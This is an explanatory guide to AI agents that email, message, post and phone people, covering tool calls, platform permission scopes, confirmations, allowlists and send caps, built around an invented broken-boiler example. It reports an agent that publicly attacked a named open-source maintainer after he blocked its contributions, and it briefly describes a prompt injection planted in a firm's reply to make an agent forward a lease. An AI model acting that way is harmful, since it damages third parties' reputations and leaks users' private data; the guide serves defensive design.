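# AI agents that message, post and call people

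## What it means for an AI agent to contact people

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a mailbox or a browser, over several steps. A person reads an ordinary chatbot's output and decides what to do next, whereas an agent's output goes straight into another program, which acts on it. AI Weirdness, a blog about the odd behaviour of AI systems, defines agents by this difference. The other program may read a file, search the web or buy a sofa. It may also send an email, publish a post or dial a number, and then someone who never asked for an agent has to deal with what the agent writes or says.

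The user is the person the agent acts for, and the agent usually writes in their name. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up and runs the agent. Often one person is both, as when someone installs an agent on a laptop and connects it to their own mailbox. A recipient is any person other than the user or operator who gets the agent's message, post or call. Outward contact is any agent action that delivers words to a recipient, and it takes four forms: email, direct message, public post and phone call.

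Developers often limit the damage an agent can do by putting it in a sandbox, where it can run only harmless commands and touch only expendable files. The blog AI Weirdness points out that an agent is no longer in a sandbox if it can email real people or post on other people's websites. The blog's author once got six emails from an agent within a minute. Another agent published an angry post about Scott Shambaugh, naming him, after he blocked its contributions to an open-source software project where he volunteers.

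### An invented example: the broken boiler

A tenant's boiler breaks in January, and the tenant asks an AI agent to get it repaired. The agent has access to the tenant's files and mailbox, a phone line and a web browser. It does four things.

1. It opens the lease and reads the clause on repairs. This touches nobody else.
2. It emails three heating firms, describes the fault and asks each for a price and a date. This is outward contact, with whoever reads the mail at each firm.
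3. It phones the firm with the earliest free slot to agree on a time. This is outward contact too, and the person who picks up has to respond on the spot.
4. A week after the repair it posts a review of the firm under the tenant's name. This is outward contact with anyone who reads the review, including the engineer who did the work.

Suppose the agent misreads the lease and doesn't realize that the landlord is supposed to arrange the repair. After step 1 the mistake is still private and the tenant can correct it without affecting anyone else, but after step 2 three firms are pricing a job that the landlord should have arranged.

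### From tool call to delivered message

A language model produces text, which can't send anything by itself. It acts on the outside world through tool calls, structured requests that software carries out, such as "send this email". Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract between an application and Claude models. The developer specifies the available operations and their inputs, and the model decides when to request one. The developer's code, or in some cases Anthropic's servers, then runs the operation.

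For the first of the tenant's emails, sent from a Gmail account, the path looks like this:

1. The application sends the tenant's request to the model, together with a list of the available tools.
2. The model returns a tool call: the name of a sending tool, plus the firm's address, a subject line and the text of the message. Nothing has left the tenant's account yet.
3. The application reads those values and builds an email from them. Google, in *Create and send email messages*, sets out the procedure for Gmail: the program writes the message in the standard mail format, encodes it as a string of characters, and hands it to a function named messages.send.
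4. Google's servers look up which server takes mail for the firm's domain and transmit the message to it, sometimes by way of other servers.
5. The application passes the result, typically an identification number for the sent message, back to the model. The model then makes its next tool call or finishes with an answer to the tenant.

Software can intervene between the second and third of these steps, because a tool call has no effect until a program executes it. The software can check the address or show the tenant the text before the email is sent. Without such a check, the email goes out as soon as the program runs.

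*Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2008), the technical standard for passing mail between servers, says that once a server has confirmed receiving a message, it must either deliver it or report that it failed to. By then, the sending side no longer controls the message. Failure reports go to the sender's address and may arrive well after the agent has its identification number. An agent can therefore tell the tenant that it has contacted three firms when one of the addresses doesn't exist. To find out, it would have to check the mailbox again later.

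The same design makes the agent fast. A single response from the model can contain several tool calls, so the emails to all three firms can go out in one round. The application repeats the cycle for as long as the model keeps requesting tools, which is how a recipient can receive a burst of emails that no person would have typed.

No step in this process labels the text as written by a model. Google's sample code puts the mailbox account's address in the "From" line, so a heating firm sees an ordinary email from the tenant.

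### With or without a send tool

Anthropic's *Gmail* page lists 24 tools that Claude can use with a connected Gmail account. Most search, read, label or tidy. Three send mail (send_message, reply and forward), and a fourth, create_draft, saves a message in the drafts folder. An agent with create_draft but not the other three would be draft-only, meaning that it may write a message but a person has to send it. Saving a draft is not a safeguard in itself, though, because Gmail's drafts.send function lets a program send a draft it saved earlier.

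An agent can also send email without a mail tool, by using a web browser. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025 and unrelated to the operator defined above, worked this way. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the model interpreted screenshots and used a cursor and keyboard as a person would. Such an agent can open the tenant's webmail, type the firm's address into the form and click "Send", and the firm gets the same email as it would from an agent with a mail tool.

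Messages are easier to control when an agent sends them through a tool call than when it clicks on a web page. A call to send_message is identifiable by name, so software can hold back every such call. The same click that sends an email on one page closes a menu on another, so a person or program has to work out from the page what the click will do. OpenAI relied partly on training the model to stop and ask. It also added a "watch mode", which paused the agent on sensitive sites, such as email services, whenever the user became inactive or left the page.

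An agent can also contact people by less obvious routes. Google's instructions include a send request that fits in a single typed command, so an agent that can run commands and holds a valid key to the account can send mail without a mail tool or browser. Calendars and shared files can deliver words too. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude can manage the attendee list of a calendar event and share files from Google Drive. If the agent adds the heating firm to an event for the repair, Google will normally email the firm an invitation. A useful test is whether an action delivers words to a recipient, whatever the tool is called. Removing the send tool therefore doesn't make an agent draft-only while one of these other routes stays open.

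### The four forms compared

Direct messages include texts from a phone (SMS and its newer replacement, RCS), Apple's iMessage, and private messages on workplace or social platforms.

| Form | Who receives it | How fast | Does a record remain? | Can the sender withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | The people addressed, and anyone they forward it to | Usually within seconds or minutes; they read it when they choose | Yes, normally in both mailboxes | Generally not, once the recipient's mail server has accepted it |
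| Direct message | One person or a closed group | Within seconds, often with an alert on the phone | Yes, normally on both sides | On some services, for a time; not with plain SMS |
| Public post | Anyone, including people it names and people who find it years later | At once, though readers may come much later | Yes, in public, and in any copies | The author can usually delete the original, but not other people's copies |
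| Phone call | Whoever answers, or a voicemail box | Live | A log entry; the words themselves only if someone records or transcribes them | No |

The damage a mistake does depends on how the agent contacts people. If the agent emails the firm a wrong address for the flat, both sides have the error in writing, and a second email can correct it. If it gives the wrong address over the phone, the engineer has a handwritten note, but the tenant may have no record unless the agent's software kept a transcript. On a call, though, the other person can immediately say that the street doesn't exist.

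The public post differs from the other kinds of contact because the agent doesn't choose who sees it. Shambaugh, quoted in AI Weirdness, worried less about people who would read the angry post and look into what had happened than about other AI systems. A future employer might ask a chatbot to review his job application, and the chatbot might find the post and repeat its accusations. The tenant's review raises a smaller version of the same problem, since later customers will see it even if the engineer never does.

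An agent that messages its own user is not making outward contact. *Your Google Messages chats are getting a ChatGPT upgrade* (Sood, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI began letting some subscribers text with their "dots", its always-on personal agents. A dot can text its user when a product's price drops. That message travels over the same phone network as any other text, but it goes to the person who asked for it. If the dot texted the shop, it would be making outward contact, with the shop's staff as recipients.

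### The vocabulary of control

The tenant's first means of control is the scope, a named permission that a platform grants to an application, such as permission to read or send mail. To send mail, Google's sample program requests a scope named GMAIL_SEND. If the tenant's agent has permission only to read mail, Google's servers will reject a request to send it, whatever the model produces.

An agent that has permission to send may still have to stop for a confirmation, a pause in which the user must accept a specific action before the agent carries it out. The tenant might see the text of each email and the three addresses, then press a button to approve them. Pre-approval removes this pause because the user gives permission in advance, either in the first request or in a setting. "Write to any heating firm in town, you don't have to check with me" is pre-approval for step 2 of the example.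 It probably doesn't cover the phone call, and it clearly doesn't cover the review.

Developers test whether an agent stops to ask for confirmation when it should, and they report the result as confirmation recall, the share of test cases needing a confirmation in which the agent asked for one. An agent that asks in 45 out of 50 such cases has a recall of 90%. The measure doesn't count needless questions, so an agent that asked before every action would score 100%, even though its user would soon stop reading the questions.

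Once the firms write back, their replies expose the agent to the risk of prompt injection, which is text that someone places in a page, email or file so that an agent reading it takes it for an instruction. A reply that looks like a quotation for the repair could include a line telling the agent to forward the lease to an unknown address. An agent that can only read might at worst give the tenant a false summary, but one that can also send messages could forward the lease.

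Disclosure means telling the recipient that an AI is writing or speaking, and on whose behalf. In the boiler case, one sentence at the top of each email would be enough. The mail system doesn't add that sentence, so the agent or the tenant has to.

### How products moved from drafting to sending

When OpenAI released Operator in January 2025, the agent was meant to stop before sending any email. In one of the company's examples, it drafted a password reset request in Gmail and asked the user whether to send it. Before the release, OpenAI had run the model without safeguards on 100 typical tasks and counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could easily undo eight of them within minutes. The other five were potentially severe or hard to reverse, including an email to the wrong recipient. One misdirected email in 100 mixed tasks is too few to estimate a rate, but the model made the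 mistake without anyone trying to trick it.

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the successor to Operator, in July 2025. It still required users to actively oversee the agent when it sent email (*Introducing ChatGPT agent*, 2025). The agent could use its direct connection to a mailbox only to get information, such as a summary of the day's messages. For it to act on a site, the user had to log in through the agent's browser. OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent and now points users to ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks that it launched in July 2026 (*ChatGPT agent* help page).

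Anthropic instead used dedicated tools. An early version of its help page *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar Integrations* said that Claude could not create or modify emails. Anthropic then added drafting, and in August 2026 it added sending to the Gmail connection, which Schoon covered in *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*. Sending without approval is optional, and Claude asks first by default. By late November, Anthropic also offered an "Auto mode" in which Claude can send an email without asking unless an automated check flags it.

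ChatGPT can also send email from the chat window through a connected Gmail or Outlook account. TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* found that it couldn't attach a file. On 20 August 2026, OpenAI added a plugin that lets ChatGPT on a Mac send iMessage, SMS and RCS messages, according to its *ChatGPT Business* release notes. By default, the user must first approve the text and recipients. On 29 September, OpenAI launched its dots, which can work on their own, according to the company's *Introducing dots*. An agent that runs in the background will more often have something to send when its user isn't looking at the screen.

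OpenAI may add phone calls next. In late November 2026, *ChatGPT is eyeing Gemini's job on Android* (Mehta and AssembleDebug, 2026) reported evidence that OpenAI was testing a version of its Android app that could place calls and send texts with the user's permission. OpenAI had not yet released those features.

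## Choosing between drafting and sending

Anyone who connects an agent to a mailbox must decide whether it may send messages or only write drafts. Users have objected to both options. In July 2026, when Claude could write drafts in Gmail but not send them, Dash (2026), promoting a rival connection that could send, called Claude's "practically useless" in *How to Send and Manage Gmail Emails from Claude*. Anthropic added sending a month later, and TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'* collected complaints from people who didn't want Claude to send their email. One user feared that Claude would reveal their costs to a client, and said an apology from Claude wouldn't win the client back.

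Sending with a confirmation lies between the two, and a user can also apply different settings to different messages.

### Why control sending separately

Suppose the tenant's agent corrects the boiler's model number in the tenant's notes, then emails the number to a heating firm. Five features of the email might justify controlling it more strictly than the edit, though some distinguish the two more clearly than others.

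Someone at the firm has to read the email, and that person had no say in whether the tenant uses an agent. The file edit affects only the tenant, who chose the agent and can stop using it. The difference is smaller if the file is a spreadsheet that a whole office relies on.

The email is also hard to undo. Software can restore a file from a copy saved before an edit, but nothing can return the firm to its state before somebody read the message. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), which tests agents on errands in a simulated world, takes this into account by grading the final state of every simulated business and mailbox, as well as what the agent said.

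When an agent sends an email, it writes in the user's name. If it emails "yes, go ahead", the firm may order parts, but the same words in the tenant's notes don't commit anyone.

A message can also carry private data out, whereas an edit may copy a phone number from one private file to another but leaves it with the tenant. An agent that writes to other people therefore has to judge whether each fact belongs where it is being sent. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* gives the example of a home address, which belongs in a delivery form but not in a group conversation about a friend's birthday dinner.

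Ease of repetition is the weakest of the five reasons, because an agent can alter a thousand files as easily as it can send a thousand emails. But the user can restore all the files at once from a good backup, whereas each of the thousand recipients has to deal with their own email.

So irreversibility and scale are matters of degree, and a careless file edit can be both hard to undo and large in scale. The other three reasons depend on words reaching another person, which doesn't happen when an agent edits a private file.

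Users seem to care whether an agent drafts a message or sends it. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, nearly all the students were dissatisfied with a task in which the agent sent an email without showing it to them first. The study recommends a preview and a confirmation before any action that is irreversible or visible to others, and letting users set how much freedom the agent has for each type of action. This is evidence about what people want from an agent, and doesn't establish how many mistakes a preview would catch.

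### Three objections

Deleting a file can do more harm than sending an email. A tenant who loses the only photographs of a leak is worse off than one whose email contains a typo. In OpenAI's early test of Operator, only one of the five most serious errors was a misdirected email. Two were bulk removals of email labels, one was a wrong item in a food order, and one was a medication reminder with the wrong date, which involved no recipient and could have been the most dangerous of the five.

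The objection is right that other actions need control as well. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, lists deleting data with sending, posting and submitting as actions the agent should always ask about immediately beforehand. Anthropic likewise has Claude ask by default before it puts a Google Drive file in the trash. Under OpenAI's guide, the agent may move or rename files without asking again if the user's first request allowed it. But users can back up files without anyone else's help and then supervise deletions less closely, whereas a backup doesn't help once someone has read what the agent sent or posted.

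A second objection is that limiting agents to drafting removes much of their benefit. The best evidence comes from clinics that have tried AI drafts of replies to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots seldom used the drafts and almost always had to edit those they used. Measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a primary care trial in which Tai-Seale and colleagues examined 10,679 replies. Doctors with access to AI drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying, and their replies were longer.

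Many of these pilots used GPT-4, an old model by now, so drafts from newer models may need fewer edits, though someone still has to read them. The results give little support for letting the agent send medical replies itself, since the doctors were making substantive changes to the drafts. For a simple enquiry to a heating firm, reading the draft takes seconds, and the main drawback of only drafting is delay. The firm may give its free slot to someone else before the tenant opens the drafts folder. Asking the tenant to confirm the message on their phone would avoid most of that delay.

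A user can also do some of the reviewing in advance. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes a system that lets the user rehearse a task with simulated recipients before the agent writes to real ones. In its worked example, an organiser, Lee, reviews invitations to four speakers. When a simulated speaker asks to take part by Zoom, the agent checks with Lee, who allows it. The rules Lee sets in rehearsal then guide the agent when it sends real emails, so it meets fewer unexpected situations. However, a rehearsal can only cover the situations that the simulation produces.

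The third objection is that people send drafts they haven't read. Draft-only then provides no check on the content, but it still limits volume, because a person has to send each message. It would have prevented the burst of six emails in a minute that the AI Weirdness author received. The doctors' edits show that professionals will correct drafts, but a tenant with twelve drafts to review on a Sunday evening may be less careful, and more requests for review would probably make this worse. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* counts it as good behaviour when an agent asks before doing something the user hasn't clearly authorized, but calls an agent that asks about everything useless. This is a reason to ask users to review only the messages that need it.

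### Actions that notify people without a send button

Before sorting messages, the user or developer has to know which actions produce them. The entries below describe some of the less obvious actions and what happens if a program makes the request with the notification setting left at its default. They are based on the platforms' own documentation: Google's *Events* on calendars, *Method* on Drive permissions and *Use comments, action items, & emoji reactions*; Microsoft's developer pages for Outlook and OneDrive; and *About notifications* from GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

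| Action | Does it notify people by default? | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook event with attendees | Yes | The server sends every attendee an invitation |
| Google Calendar event with guests | No email | Google warns that some emails may go out anyway |
| Sharing a Google Drive file with a person | Yes, by email | A program can turn this off, except when it transfers ownership |
| Sharing a OneDrive file | No | The program has to ask for an invitation |
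| Tagging someone in a Google Docs comment | Yes, by email | The email includes the comment |
| Mentioning a username on GitHub | Yes | The mention subscribes that person to the conversation |

An agent that creates a calendar event can contact the guests even if it sends no email. According to Google's *Create events*, a new event appears on the main Google calendar of every guest, whether or not the program asks for emails, so guests can see its title and description. Conversely, if the heating firm doesn't use Google Calendar and the agent's request leaves emails off, the agent may report that it has invited the firm when the firm has received nothing.

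It is hard to tell from an agent's permissions whether an action will send someone a message. Creating an Outlook event requires permission to edit calendars, but not to send mail. Sending a OneDrive invitation requires only permission to edit files, and the invitation can include a message of up to 2,000 characters.

An agent may also have no way to turn off notifications. In *Ability to update or create an event without sending a notification email*, a request on Microsoft's community site, developers ask for a way to create Outlook events silently, for example when copying past meetings into a calendar. Google Drive has an option to share files without sending a notification, but a user of the automation service Zapier complained in *Not possible to disable the notification email sent to recipients* (2026) that Zapier's connection to Drive didn't offer it. An agent's developer therefore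 has to check for the option in both the platform and the connector.

Undoing one of these actions can mean contacting people again. In *Deleting Outlook events sends a lot of emails*, a developer describes how Outlook sent a separate cancellation for every event when they withdrew a multi-day itinerary. On GitHub, someone who has unsubscribed from a conversation starts getting notifications again if anybody mentions their username.

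Web forms have no common default because each site's owner decides where the entries go. A "request a quote" form usually goes to the firm's staff, so submitting one is effectively sending an email. OpenAI treats typing sensitive data into a form as transmission, even before the agent submits it. The agent should therefore ask for confirmation before entering the tenant's phone number.

Automatic replies are the most open-ended case because the agent changes one setting and the mail system then writes to people nobody has listed. Google's *Manage vacation settings with the Gmail API* shows how a program with permission to change basic settings can turn these replies on. Unless the user says otherwise, an agent should set an end date and restrict replies to known contacts or the user's own organization, both of which the API allows.

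*Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004) sets out further rules, which also suit an agent that composes its own replies. A responder must not blindly answer every message, and it should not answer a message whose header marks it as automatic. Without the second rule, two responders can keep answering each other indefinitely. For absence notices, Moore recommends waiting seven days before sending someone the same notice again.

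Developers can control these hidden routes the same way they control email. OpenWork Labs' *Create an Outlook calendar event as the calling member* describes a calendar tool that requires an extra confirmation value in the request whenever an event has attendees, because Microsoft will send them invitations. An agent using this tool can block out an afternoon for its user without that value, but it can't invite anyone by accident. Similar conditions would work for file sharing and comments that tag someone.

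### A procedure for sorting messages

The reasons for controlling sending suggest a procedure.

1. Check whether the action delivers words to a recipient, including by the hidden routes above. If it doesn't, ordinary precautions for files are enough, such as a backup and a question before deletion.
2. Answer the four questions in the table below.
3. Apply the strictest answer. A message can be short, correctable and addressed to a single person, and still reveal something private.
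4. If an answer is unclear, choose the stricter of the likely settings.

| | Send freely | Send with confirmation | Draft-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the recipient? | Someone already discussing this matter with the user | Someone new who invites such messages, such as a firm with an enquiries address | The public, a stranger who hasn't invited contact, or someone in a dispute with the user |
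| What is the content? | Routine facts that the user has agreed to share | Personal details, money or an agreement | An accusation, an apology or anything else that needs the user's own words |
| How many messages? | One at a time, up to a fixed limit | A short list that the user can check | An open-ended number |
| What would repair a mistake? | A brief correction | A correction, after some cost to the recipient | Nothing would fully repair it |

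An agent can ask for confirmation before sending a message that the user only needs to check, but leaving a draft is better when the user ought to rewrite the message or may decide not to send it.

The first column is more permissive than OpenAI's guide, which calls for confirmation every time an agent sends something on the user's behalf. An exception to that rule is worth making for small factual replies, but only to addresses the user has approved in advance, so that a prompt injection can't redirect the replies to a stranger.

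Applied to the broken boiler, the procedure gives these results:

| Action | Setting | Deciding factor |
|---|---|---|
| Read the lease | Outside the procedure | No recipient |
| Email three firms for prices | Send with confirmation | The firms are new to the tenant and would spend time on a mistaken request |
| Tell a firm that has replied which model the boiler is | Send freely | A routine fact in an existing conversation |
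| Accept a repair slot by email | Send with confirmation | It is an agreement, and the firm will reserve an engineer's time |
| Phone the firm to arrange a time | Confirmation before dialling | The agent may make an agreement during the call |
| Add the repair to the tenant's own calendar | Outside the procedure | No attendees |
| Invite the firm to that event | Send with confirmation | It asks the firm to commit to a time |
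| Share the lease with the firm | Draft-only | Nothing makes the firm forget private details |
| Post a review | Draft-only | It is public and judges someone's work |

The tenant can approve the three enquiries together. OpenAI recommends grouping well-defined actions that are about to happen into a single confirmation, so one screen could show all three addresses and the text. The calendar invitation and the repair slot could also share a confirmation. A phone call has no finished text to approve, so the tenant would approve the number, the purpose and limits such as acceptable dates and the highest price.

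None of this catches the agent's misreading of the lease. The tenant could read three accurate, polite emails and approve them all, even though the landlord should be arranging the repair. The confirmation would be more useful if it also gave the agent's reason for writing: "Your lease makes you responsible for boiler repairs." The tenant might know that this is wrong, or at least check the clause.

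## Giving an agent permission to send on email and messaging platforms

A scope is the firmest limit a user can put on which messages an agent may send, because the platform's own servers enforce it. But platforms designed most of their scopes for ordinary applications, and the limits don't always match what a cautious user would want. Gmail, for instance, has no scope that lets an application write drafts without also letting it send email.

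### How an application gets a scope

Most large platforms grant scopes through OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets an application act in someone's account without learning their password. X's *OAuth 2.0 Authorization Code Flow with PKCE* sets out a typical version. Suppose the tenant wants an agent to post the review of the heating firm on X, the social network:

1. The application sends the tenant's browser to a page on X. The web address includes the application's identity, the scopes it wants and, normally, a scrambled form of a secret that the application has just generated.
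2. X shows the tenant a consent screen with the access that the application is requesting, and the tenant accepts or refuses.
3. If the tenant accepts, X sends the browser back to the application with a short-lived code. The application has 30 seconds to exchange the code for an access token, a string of characters that works as a key. It must also present the original secret, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it.
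4. The application attaches the token to each request. X's servers check that the token's scopes cover the request, and reject it if they don't.

The access token lasts two hours by default. If the application also requested the offline.access scope, X issues a refresh token, which the application can exchange for new access tokens without asking the tenant again. An agent that waits days for replies needs a way to renew access like this, but one that finishes in an afternoon doesn't.

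The tenant consents to an application once and doesn't approve individual messages. Any program that holds the token can then do everything the token's scopes allow. In an organization, an administrator may consent instead of the user. Microsoft accepts consent from either, depending on the permission.

### Gmail ties drafting to sending

Google publishes a list of Gmail scopes, and four of them matter most for an agent that handles mail:

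| Scope | Read mail | Save drafts | Send | Google's category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gmail.readonly | Yes | No | No | Restricted |
| gmail.send | No | No | Yes | Sensitive |
| gmail.compose | Drafts only | Yes | Yes | Restricted |
| gmail.modify | Yes | Yes | Yes | Restricted |

The widest of the four, gmail.modify, allows nearly everything except permanently deleting mail without going through the trash. A separate scope gives full access, including permanent deletion.

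A program needs gmail.compose, gmail.modify or full access to create a Gmail draft, according to Google's reference page for that function. All three permissions also allow sending. Google's narrow scope for add-ons, small programs that run inside Gmail while the user is working with them, also allows both drafting and sending.

As a result, users can't tell from the consent screen whether an application will send anything. Anthropic's help page for Claude's Google connections notes that Google's screen mentions permission to send email and that Claude can send it, by default only with the user's approval. But an application that only saved drafts would also have to request a scope that allows sending. If its developer later added a send button, Google's servers would accept the requests under the consent users had already given.

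Google's categories can also encourage developers to build applications that send email rather than save drafts. Applications that request restricted scopes face a stricter review, and a security assessment if they store or transmit the data on servers. Because gmail.compose is restricted and gmail.send is only sensitive, a developer has less paperwork for an application that sends email than for one that saves drafts. Nylas' *Gmail API OAuth scopes reference* warns developers that using gmail.compose does not avoid the assessment. The categories are a reasonable measure of how much of the user's data an application can reach, but they don't measure what it can do to recipients.

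### Microsoft separates them but bundles drafting with reading

Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach Outlook and other Microsoft 365 services, has separate permissions for handling mail (Mail.ReadWrite) and sending it (Mail.Send). Mail.ReadWrite lets an application create and edit drafts but not send them. The more powerful version also excludes sending, according to *Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite*, an entry in an online reference to Graph permissions. Microsoft's servers enforce this limit, so an Outlook agent with only Mail.ReadWrite cannot send email through Graph.

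However, an agent that only needs Mail.ReadWrite to leave a draft for the tenant can also read, change and delete all of the user's mail. In 2021 a developer asked Microsoft for a write-only permission, calling the existing one far too broad (poiuytrez (2021), in *Mail.Write permission granularity*).

It can also alter messages that have already arrived. An agent could change the price in a heating firm's quotation, and the tenant's copy would no longer match the firm's. From 31 December 2026, Microsoft will require an application to have an advanced permission and an administrator's consent to change the subject, body or recipients of any message that isn't a draft, according to its *Upcoming Breaking Changes to Modifying Sensitive Email Properties via Graph API* (2026).

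What the Mail.Send permission allows depends on the type of token. With a user token, the application sends as the person who signed in. An application token belongs to the program itself and involves no signed-in user. If an administrator has approved Mail.Send for it, the program can send as any user, as Microsoft's *Send Outlook messages from another user* explains. A company that sets up an agent this way for one employee has therefore allowed it to send email as anyone at the company. Exchange, Microsoft's mail system, has a separate feature that limits an application to particular mailboxes, and an administrator who uses application tokens for an agent should turn it on.

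### Slack, X, Telegram and WhatsApp

Slack, a workplace chat service, uses a single scope, chat:write, for posting in channels and sending direct messages (see Slack's *chat.postMessage method*). An application with this scope can open a direct conversation with a colleague using that person's ID. To post in every public channel, it also needs chat:write.public. A third scope, chat:write.customize, lets the application change the name and picture beside a message so that it appears to come from a person in the conversation. Slack allows this only with that person's permission. Agents rarely need this scope. Slack's usual deletion function won't remove a message that an application has posted as someone else.

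Slack generally allows one message per second in each channel and several hundred per minute across a workspace. These limits keep the service running, but an agent could stay within them and still message every employee of a medium-sized company within minutes.

On X, the scope tweet.write covers posting and reposting, and dm.write covers direct messages, so the tenant could let an agent publish the review without letting it write privately to the engineer. Posting and deleting require the same scopes, according to X's list of permissions by function, so an agent that can post can also delete anything the tenant has posted, including the agent's own mistakes. X lists no scope for drafts.

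Telegram and WhatsApp limit who may start a conversation. On Telegram, a bot (an account that a program runs) can't write to someone who hasn't first messaged it or joined a group with it. WhatsApp lets a business reply freely for 24 hours after a customer's last message. Outside that window, the business may send only templates that WhatsApp has approved, and only to people who have agreed to hear from the business. These rules protect recipients directly, unlike the scopes on Gmail, Slack and X. However, Telegram's rule applies only to bots, so a program that logs in to the tenant's own account can write to strangers just as the tenant can.

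### When the agent's software has to enforce the limit

Since Gmail has no draft-only scope, the agent's software has to limit the agent to drafting. The simplest method is to give the model no tool for sending. The application still holds a token that allows sending, but the model can only request operations that its tools provide.

Users of Claude's Gmail connection can switch off individual tools. If they turn off send_message, reply and forward, the agent can still write drafts but can't send email through this connection, because Anthropic lists no tool for sending a saved draft. A careful user would also turn off create_filter, because Gmail filters can forward incoming mail automatically, though only to an address that the account has already verified.

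On Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, an owner must enable the connection before members can use it. Owners also decide whether members may let Claude send without asking each time. If the organization uses Google Workspace, Google's suite for businesses, its Google administrator may also need to mark Claude as a trusted application. The owner, the Google administrator and the member can therefore all set limits on the same agent.

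The documentation can mislead people deciding whether to connect a mailbox. A setup page from Anthropic describes the Gmail connection as read-only and unable to create or send email, but the tool list and the help page both contradict this. The description is probably left over from an earlier version of the connection. Checking the current tools is safer than relying on a summary.

Google runs a Gmail server for agents that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools. Google made its Workspace MCP servers generally available in November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Google Workspace Updates & Release Notes* (2026). When an agent calls a sensitive tool such as send_message, the server can return a form that the user must accept before Google carries out the action. Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server* also describes a second address,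 with fewer tools, for applications that can't display these forms. Programs that run unattended can use only actions that need no approval.

A bug in the agent's software can't skip this confirmation, which makes it stronger than one that exists only in that software. But Google describes the forms as a feature of its servers for agents, so a program that used the same scope to call Gmail's ordinary sending function presumably wouldn't trigger one.

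Administrators can set further limits. For the work agents listed in Google's administrator console, they can trust an agent, block it, or restrict it to scopes they name. They can use the restricted level to make an agent read-only, but not to make it draft-only in Gmail, because Gmail has no draft-only scope. For automated workflows built in Google's Workspace Studio, administrators can require a user's approval before any step that shares data outside the organization (Google's *Require approval for flows*).

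### Allowlists, caps and a separate mailbox

An agent whose scope allows sending can write to any address. To restrict recipients, developers use an allowlist of the addresses or domains the agent may write to. Nylas, which sells developers a connection to mail providers, recommends putting the check in a single function that every outgoing message must pass through. The function examines the "To", "Cc" and "Bcc" fields and rejects the whole message if any recipient isn't approved. This blocks messages to addresses the model has invented, unless those addresses fall within an approved domain.

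Approving whole domains works for an agent that writes only to colleagues and one customer, but it doesn't suit the tenant. If one of the heating firms uses a Gmail address, approving gmail.com would let the agent write to anyone with a Gmail account, so the tenant's list should contain the three full addresses. An allowlist can't help an agent whose job is to contact new people, so Nylas suggests relying on volume caps and human approval for such an agent.

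Replies need a stricter rule, because the email the agent is answering might contain a prompt injection with a new address. Nylas recommends that the software take the recipients from the original message and let the model write only the body. The boiler agent could then reply to a firm, but instructions in the firm's email couldn't make it copy in somebody else.

A cap limits the damage from an agent stuck in a loop. Nylas suggests starting with 50 messages an hour and 200 a day for each mailbox, figures it offers as sensible defaults without test results behind them. They are far too generous for the boiler, where ten messages a day would be plenty. The company's sample code for the hourly cap also has gaps that a developer should fix before copying it:

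- It counts messages, not recipients, so one email to 300 people uses up only one of the 50.
- It keeps the count in the program's memory, so the count returns to zero whenever the program restarts.
- It attaches a unique key to each request so that the mail service can recognize a repeat and not send it twice. But the code generates a new key every time the function runs. If the connection fails after the email has gone out and the agent calls the function again, the firm will get two copies. The key has to stay the same across attempts.

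Some of these controls can run outside the developer's code. Nylas also sells mailboxes for agents, and its servers enforce a daily cap and a list of blocked recipients for those mailboxes. The developer's software still has to enforce the hourly cap. Using both caps makes sense, because a daily limit of 200 doesn't stop an agent from sending 200 emails in five minutes.

Before letting an agent send messages, a developer can do a dry run, in which the agent writes complete messages and chooses recipients but the software only records them. Nylas recommends that the dry run last at least 14 days, and that the agent should not be allowed to send if it addressed even one message to the wrong person. A dry run can catch errors that a domain allowlist misses, such as an email to the wrong employee at an approved company.

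An agent that can use only a separate mailbox, with its own address, can't read or leak the tenant's old correspondence, and the tenant can close the account without losing anything else. If something goes wrong, it is clear whether the tenant or the agent wrote a particular email. However, the tenant may miss the firms' replies, and a firm may hesitate to answer an address it can't connect with a customer. A separate mailbox is probably the better arrangement for an agent that runs all year, but it may be more trouble than it saves for a single boiler repair.

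### Tool labels in the Model Context Protocol

An application that connects to an unfamiliar MCP server needs some way of telling which tools are risky. The protocol lets a server label its tools, and three of the labels bear on outward contact:

| Label | What it means | If the server leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool doesn't change anything | The application should assume that it does |
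| destructiveHint | The tool may destroy or overwrite something, and not only add to it | The application should assume that it may |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside parties or systems | The application should assume that it does |

Applications mostly use the labels to decide when to ask for confirmation, according to the Model Context Protocol blog (2026). For example, an application might run a read-only tool immediately but show a warning before running a destructive one.

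None of the three labels identifies a tool that sends messages. Sending an email overwrites nothing, so a developer could honestly label send_message as non-destructive, even though nobody can undo it. An application that asks only before destructive actions would then send the email without asking. The openWorldHint label comes closer, but it also applies to a web search. It would be better for applications to ask before using any tool that is open-world and not read-only. This rule would cover sending and posting, along with some harmless actions.

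The labels are also only as reliable as the server that supplies them. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, questioned how an application could use a label it couldn't trust. The project decided to call all the labels hints and to tell applications to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a server the application trusts. In practice, most applications trust any server the user has installed.

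The labels can help an application choose sensible defaults, but they can't enforce a limit on an agent. The project tells developers to base safety guarantees on controls that don't depend on labels, such as network restrictions. An allowlist in the sending function is another such control, because it works the same way whether the label is true, false or missing.

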